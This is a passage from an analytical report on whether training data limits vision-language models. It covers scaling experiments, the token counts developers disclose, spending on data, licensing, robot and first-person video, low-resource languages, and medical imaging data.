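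A second experiment controlled for the captions. The team trained three encoders on the same 2 billion presentations of recaptioned images, attached each to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned the language model with the encoder frozen. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 54.4 for an encoder trained by matching, 55.9 for one trained with a separate network that writes captions, and 57.2 for GenLIP. The first two also had a short extra training stage at higher resolution, so the comparison slightly favoured them. But GenLIP scored six points below the caption-writing design on OCRBench.

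Training GenLIP for longer on the same billion images gave small gains. Its average score was 56.3 after one pass, 57.2 after two and 58.9 after eight, or about 0.9 points per doubling. At that rate, matching the 2.8-point gain from changing the objective would take just over three doublings, or roughly nine times as much training. Changing the objective therefore saved compute, but because the longer training reused the same images, the experiment doesn't show that GenLIP could do as well with fewer distinct images.

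A second stage of training on new data helped more than the seven extra passes over the old data. It used 39 million images with long captions, at their original proportions and with up to 1,024 tokens each. This stage added less than 0.5% to the number of presentations and raised the score from 58.9 to 62.6. The gain on OCRBench was 12 points. Resolution and captions changed together, so the result could be due to either.

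### Points per doubling

The table shows roughly how much the average benchmark score rose in these experiments per doubling of each input.

| Input that doubles | Source | Range | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Dong and colleagues | 2 to 36.5 million | 1.7 |
| Captioned images in pretraining | Dong and colleagues | 8 to 256 million | under 0.2 |
| Passes over the same billion images | *Let ViT Speak* | 1 to 8 | 0.9 |
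| Size of the image encoder | *Let ViT Speak* | 0.3 to 1.1 billion parameters | 2.0 |
| Size of the language model | *Let ViT Speak* | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 4.1 |
| Size of the language model | *20/20 Vision Language Models* | 1 to 4 billion parameters | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Size of the language model, with encoder | Chen and colleagues | 0.43 to 2.2 billion active parameters | 6.0 |
| Size of the language model, without encoder | Chen and colleagues | 0.43 to 2.2 billion active parameters | 6.6 |

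On these figures, a larger language model helps more than any increase in data. But each row averages a different set of tests, and the starting points differ. Chen and colleagues' smallest model with an encoder scored 8 points lower than the next size up, which is only a third larger. Excluding that first step lowers their slopes to 3.0 for models with an encoder and 5.5 for models without one.

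Doubling one input usually changes another. Chen and colleagues kept the number of tokens at about 100 billion, so a model twice the size also used about twice the compute. In *Let ViT Speak* and *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the larger language models had already used more compute for training on text, which the comparison leaves out. Dong and colleagues' fine-tuning figure also includes the effect of training in order of difficulty.

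The gains from curating data and enlarging the model also depend on each other. *20/20 Vision Language Models* found that doubling the language model's size added 2.9 points on the original data and 3.4 on the curated data. Researchers also can't determine from small models how steep the curves are for large ones. The biggest runs by Chen and colleagues used about 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10^26.

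Design changes don't fit the scale, because a developer can make each one only once. Changing the objective added 2.8 points in *Let ViT Speak*, and a pretrained encoder added 6.5 to 11.4 points in Chen and colleagues' models. Data curation also gives a one-off gain, which was 7 points on tests that DatologyAI had not prepared for.

The table also leaves out cost. Doubling ByteDance's 36.5 million fine-tuning examples would mean finding or generating another 36.5 million of the same quality, but the model would be no more expensive to run. Doubling the language model from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters needs no new image data, but it roughly doubles the compute for every answer. A company with many users might therefore prefer a 1.7-point gain from more data to a 4-point gain from a larger model.

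## What developers' disclosures and spending show

A company can measure how much another million examples or a larger network would improve its models, then decide what to buy. Outsiders rarely see these measurements, but they can see some of the decisions. If data limits vision-language models, developers should be paying for it, rationing it and finding ways around the shortage.

### Image and video tokens

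Developers count training data in different units, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) distinguishes four counts: raw examples, slots in packed training sequences, tokens the model has to predict, and tokens of each input type. Video's share of a dataset can depend heavily on the unit. *InternVideo3* (2026) describes a mixture in which videos are 15% of the 16 million examples but 43% of the 13.5 billion tokens, because the average video example has about 2,400 tokens and the average image example fewer than 500.

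The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an unusually full breakdown of a large model's training data. The main pretraining stage used 0.92 trillion tokens of text, 1.99 trillion of audio, 0.95 trillion of images, 0.14 trillion of silent video and 0.29 trillion of video with sound. Images make up 22% of the total and video 10%. At 256 tokens per image, the image tokens represent about 3.7 billion images, less than a third of DataComp's public pool. A shortage of images therefore can't have limited this model, though a shortage of good ones might have.

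The Qwen team also reports more than 100 million hours of audio and video. At the audio encoder's rate of 6.25 tokens per second, the audio tokens alone would cover about 88 million hours, so most of the material is probably sound without pictures. A hundred million hours is 4% of the footage on YouTube but about the total length of the podcasts Epoch AI counted. Audio could therefore run short sooner than images, unless most of the Qwen team's audio came from video soundtracks.

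Two other large developers give token totals without a breakdown. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists four pretraining stages totaling 2.17 trillion tokens and describes their contents without figures. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 1 trillion tokens for training the image encoder and 15 trillion for joint training on text, images and video.

An experiment by the Kimi team may indicate the undisclosed share of visual tokens in its final model's joint training. The team trained three models with 10% visual tokens overall. The first used 10% throughout, the second trained on text alone for half the run and then with 20% visual tokens, and the third trained on text alone for 80% of the run and then with 50%. The first model scored best, with 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text, compared with 39.0 and 61.5 for the third. The team concluded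 that the ratio of visual to text tokens matters little. But the experiment tested only timing, since the overall share never changed, and a model with 20% throughout might have done better. If the final model also used 10%, its joint training included about 1.5 trillion visual tokens, close to the 1.4 trillion for images and video in Qwen3.5-Omni.

Smaller models use a larger share of visual data. The pretraining mixture in *InternVL3.5* (2025) has 250 billion tokens and is 71% multimodal. *MindVL* (2025) reports 447 billion tokens, of which about 80 billion, or 18%, are visual instruction data. That share is far below the 70% that worked best in DataComp-VLM, but some of MindVL's 256 billion warm-up tokens cover charts, screens and object locations and may resemble instruction data.

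*UVU* (2026) reports 1.04 trillion training tokens for a model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The data comes from FineVision, Cambrian-7M, The Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision and the team's own collection. Based on the earlier estimate of FineVision's size, the four public collections together hold at most about 100 billion tokens, so around nine tenths of the training must have used private data or repeated public data.

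Other developers say even less. The French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and disclosed that it used 3,800 GPUs and that the model has about 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, but gave no token count. It promises more details on the architecture, benchmarks and post-training, but doesn't mention the pretraining data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a page about a smaller Mistral model, lists the training data collection as "Undisclosed". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally publish no token counts for their strongest models.

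| Report | Tokens in multimodal training | What it gives for images and video | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | 15 trillion, plus 1 trillion for the encoder | Tests with 10% visual tokens | Share in the final model |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | 4.3 trillion | Images 0.95 trillion, video 0.43 trillion | Number of distinct images |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | 2.17 trillion | Counts of examples for several kinds of data | Token share |
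| *UVU* | 1.04 trillion | Names of public sources | Any split |
| *MindVL* | 447 billion | Visual instruction data, 80 billion | Split of the other stages |
| *InternVL3.5* | 250 billion | 71% multimodal | Unit of the ratio |
| *InternVideo3* | 13.5 billion | Image–text 4.1 billion, video 5.8 billion | Nothing major for this stage |
| Mistral (Large 4) | Not given | Size of the image encoder | All token counts |

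### What developers say held them back

The Kimi team suggests that a shortage of good visual data may have hurt its attempt to teach a model to use tools on images, for example to crop a photograph and look more closely at one part. In early experiments, fine-tuning on text and images together worked much worse than on text alone, "possibly because of the lack of high-quality vision data". Good text examples were plentiful and varied, but the usual visual examples, which people write by hand or get from models with careful prompts, often show only simple diagrams and basic operations such as cropping and rotating. The team didn't test its explanation, and the problem may have been that the visual examples were too narrow as much as too few.

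It avoided the problem by having the model handle images through Python code, which text examples can teach. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as counting objects and reading charts. Scores kept rising as the team spent more compute on this stage, and the team reused successful attempts as new fine-tuning examples. The finished model scored 92.3 on OCRBench and 90.1 on MathVista, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time. But on BabyVision, a test of basic perception, it scored 36.5 to Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7. So compute made up for missing examples on some tasks but not all.

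Moonshot also limited how many times the model could train on each source. Such a limit matters only when the developer wants to use more of a source than exists, so some kinds of data were probably scarce even in a mixture of 15 trillion tokens.

The Qwen team calls data quality "a critical determinant" of how well vision-language models perform, and says that public and synthetic datasets are often noisy and repetitive. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on only about 1.2 million examples, two thirds of them with images or video, compared with the 24 million in FineVision. But Qwen3-VL's pretraining had already included much of the material that other developers save for fine-tuning, so the smaller number doesn't show that the model needed few examples.

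| Kind of data in Qwen3-VL's pretraining | Amount | How Alibaba got the answers or labels |
|---|---|---|
| School and undergraduate exercises | over 60 million | Cleaned and reformatted existing exercises |
| Images containing text | 30 million | Models, without human annotators |
| Images containing text in 29 more languages | 30 million | Synthetic |
| Step-by-step solutions to problems with images | over 12 million | A strong reasoning model |
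| Documents | 7 million | Models that read the layout and text |
| Captions of scientific diagrams | 6 million | Models, with other models checking |
| Questions about geometric diagrams | 2 million | Diagrams drawn by a program |
| Points to locate in diagrams | 1 million | Diagrams drawn by a program |

These add up to about 150 million items, roughly six times the number of examples in FineVision, although the categories may overlap. Open researchers have nearly caught up with ByteDance and Kuaishou in quantity, but Alibaba's figures suggest they are still far behind larger companies. An outside laboratory would also struggle to copy this data because it would need Alibaba's private images and documents, as well as capable models to label them.

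The table also shows that Alibaba responded to the shortage of labels mostly by having models write them. It used human annotators and reviewers for harder material, such as records of people operating computer screens. For things with little data, such as rare landmarks and products, it trained the model to search the web.

Changing the model was sometimes cheaper than building the data it needed. An earlier Qwen design tied each video frame's position number to absolute time. Learning this scheme took many clips spread evenly across frame rates, and that data was expensive to build. For Qwen3-VL, the team instead wrote the time as text before each group of frames, and it did the same for Qwen3.5-Omni. The redesign suggests that video data was costly and that architecture can reduce how much of it a developer needs.

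### What companies pay for data

Developers seldom publish what they spend on data, so most public figures come from the firms that sell it. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, reports on two of them. Snorkel AI was valued at more than $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, three times its value a year earlier, and its revenue grew 18-fold. The company used to sell labelling software and now sells finished datasets to research institutions, technology companies and drug makers. Mecka AI, a two-year-old company that records human movement for training humanoid robots, raised $60 million at a $500 million valuation.

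Valuations measure what investors expect, not what AI companies spend. Revenue is better evidence, but Snorkel's 18-fold revenue growth could mean a few million dollars or several hundred million, because the starting figure is missing. Snorkel's valuation only tripled, so investors paid about a sixth as much per dollar of revenue as a year before. They presumably saw that revenue had started from a small base, or doubted it would keep growing so fast.

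Even exact spending figures wouldn't show whether data is the limit. A developer gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on data improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on compute, and it may spend the same amount on data whether good data is cheap or scarce, though it gets less when data is scarce. Snorkel's revenue could have grown 18-fold because customers bought 18 times as many examples at the old price, or because they bought the same number at 18 times the price. Only the second would indicate a severe shortage. Telling the two apart would require tracking the price of an example of fixed difficulty, such as a radiologist's description of a scan, over time.

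Money is unlikely to limit ordinary annotation at the largest companies. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 21,500 hours of human work on the Molmo2 data would cost about $1.1 million, while Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. A hundred times as much annotation would cost about 1% of that bill. If companies aren't buying that much, either the extra examples improve their models very little or too few people can write the difficult ones. Specialists cost several times more per hour, but even their work would cost little compared with compute.

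Firms that sell data or related services benefit when customers believe data is the bottleneck. Fastly, which sells tools that protect websites from bots, argues in *The Video Data Myth* that AI hasn't yet "watched" the internet because of token costs and a lack of video labels. Token costs are a limit on compute, so only the missing labels are a shortage of data. Developers also have an interest in calling good data scarce, because doing so advertises the value of their own collections.

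### Permission to use data

Owners increasingly sell some uses of their material and withhold others. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, reports that Princeton University Press has let AI research products retrieve selected books but withheld the right to train models on them. Getty's 2026 agreement with OpenAI likewise covers displaying pictures. Licences for retrieval or display help current products answer questions but add nothing to the training data for future models.

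Website owners can also set different rules for crawlers that collect pages for search, for training and for AI agents. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, is testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, the site can reply with a price and code 402, the web's standard signal for "payment required".

If such systems spread, part of the access problem becomes one of cost, which depends on prices that are not yet settled. At a tenth of a cent per picture, the 3.7 billion pictures estimated for Qwen3.5-Omni would cost $3.7 million, a small expense for a large developer. At ten cents each, they would cost $370 million, and the developer would have a strong reason to choose pictures more carefully or repeat them more often.

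Court rulings on fair use will decide whether developers have to pay for training data. A broad ruling against them would make them pay for public pictures they now use without a licence. It is hard to estimate how much training data such a ruling would affect. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, for instance, describes filtering web documents and books by subject, quality and the match between text and images, but not by who holds the rights.

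Some of the largest data collections are open only to their owners. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin don't share data with outside developers, and that publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work. Google has a similar advantage with YouTube.

Owning a video platform doesn't solve every data shortage. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, and Kuaishou, which runs a rival service, both relied heavily on public fine-tuning data. Video platforms have an enormous amount of footage but few carefully answered questions about it.

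New web pages may also be less useful than old ones. Lorica cites Pew research that found significant signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Developers who want pictures surrounded by human-written text will have to discard more of each new crawl.

### Robots and first-person video

Data is scarcest where nobody had a reason to record it before AI developers wanted it. People put text and photographs on the web for their own purposes, but no similar archive existed of what robots see and do, so robotics companies have turned to videos of people.

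Lorica describes a company that trained on more than a million hours of human video. That is a little more than the public InternVid collection holds, and about 0.04% of the footage on YouTube. Another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Its software transferred the people's movements to a robot's body, drew robot arms into the video and filtered the results. The team then added demonstrations by real robots. The ninefold increase gives the model more training examples, but no rooms, objects or tasks beyond those in the original footage.

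Processing the video may be slower than collecting it. The company with the million hours raised its processing speed from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of video per week, which cut the time needed to process a million hours from about 71 weeks to a little over two. Lorica argues that data becomes useful only after this processing, so the systems that do it may become as important economically as the robots.

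Mecka AI records new data instead of converting old footage. It recruits ordinary people to wear motion sensors and film themselves with their phones while they make coffee or repair machines. The supply can grow as long as someone pays for it, so this kind of data is scarce mainly because few people were paid to make it until recently.

Robotics also has a more severe data shortage than vision-language models do. A robot has to learn which movements to make, and a video of a person's movements doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need to copy them. A model that only answers questions about first-person video needs the footage and good descriptions of it, which are much easier to get.

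### Languages with little web content

Stan reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, which counts websites rather than words and doesn't cover what people write inside closed apps. If 1.3% of Epoch AI's 500 trillion tokens of indexed web text were Chinese, that would be 6.5 trillion tokens, about a third of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs at 20 tokens per parameter. But developers in China also train on English and other languages. Moonshot pretrained the language model behind Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion text tokens, more than twice this estimate of the Chinese web.

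Photographs matter less here than text, because a picture of a bridge is equally useful in any language and a model can write the caption in Chinese. Developers can't get pictures of Chinese signs, forms and handwriting from English data, or images of places and products that mostly appear on Chinese sites.

Real training images are scarcer for languages with fewer speakers online. Alibaba synthesized about 30 million examples to teach Qwen3-VL to read text in 29 more languages, but had just over 1 million real multilingual images. Synthetic examples can teach a model the shapes of letters, but they may not prepare it for worn shop signs or hurried handwriting.

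Speech data has a similar imbalance. The audio encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni trained on 40 million hours of recordings, which a speech recognition model transcribed. The mixture was 35% Chinese, 35% English and 30% other languages, of which there were more than 20. Chinese and English therefore had 14 million hours each, and the others averaged at most 0.6 million. So although Chinese is scarce on the open web, it isn't scarce in Alibaba's own data, at least for audio. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, but it doesn't say how much data each one had.

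### Medicine

Unlike robotics companies, which had to start recording data, hospitals already have huge numbers of scans. But patient privacy keeps most scans out of public datasets, and only specialists can label them.

Developers can save specialists' time by having them write rules instead of labels. 姚 describes a project in which Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York built a model to find patients with HER2-positive disease, a cancer category that affects which treatments work. Clinical experts wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, and the team refined them by checking the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The finished model was 93% accurate, and the centre now uses it to screen patients for clinical trials.

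The method works because a program can apply a written rule to a written record. Applying a rule such as "the edge of the mass looks irregular" to a scan is harder, so medical images still need an expert or a model that already reads them well. The best existing source of expert descriptions is probably the reports radiologists already write for each scan.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and representative data whose origin they can trace, and 姚 expects the rule to keep low-quality data out of medical products once it applies in 2027. Companies that sell diagnostic systems in Europe could then hardly rely on web scans of unknown origin. China's National Data Administration is trying to increase the supply of high-quality data, with a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in health care and several other sectors. If hospitals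 contribute scans together with their radiologists' reports, the plan would produce image–text pairs that web crawlers can't reach.
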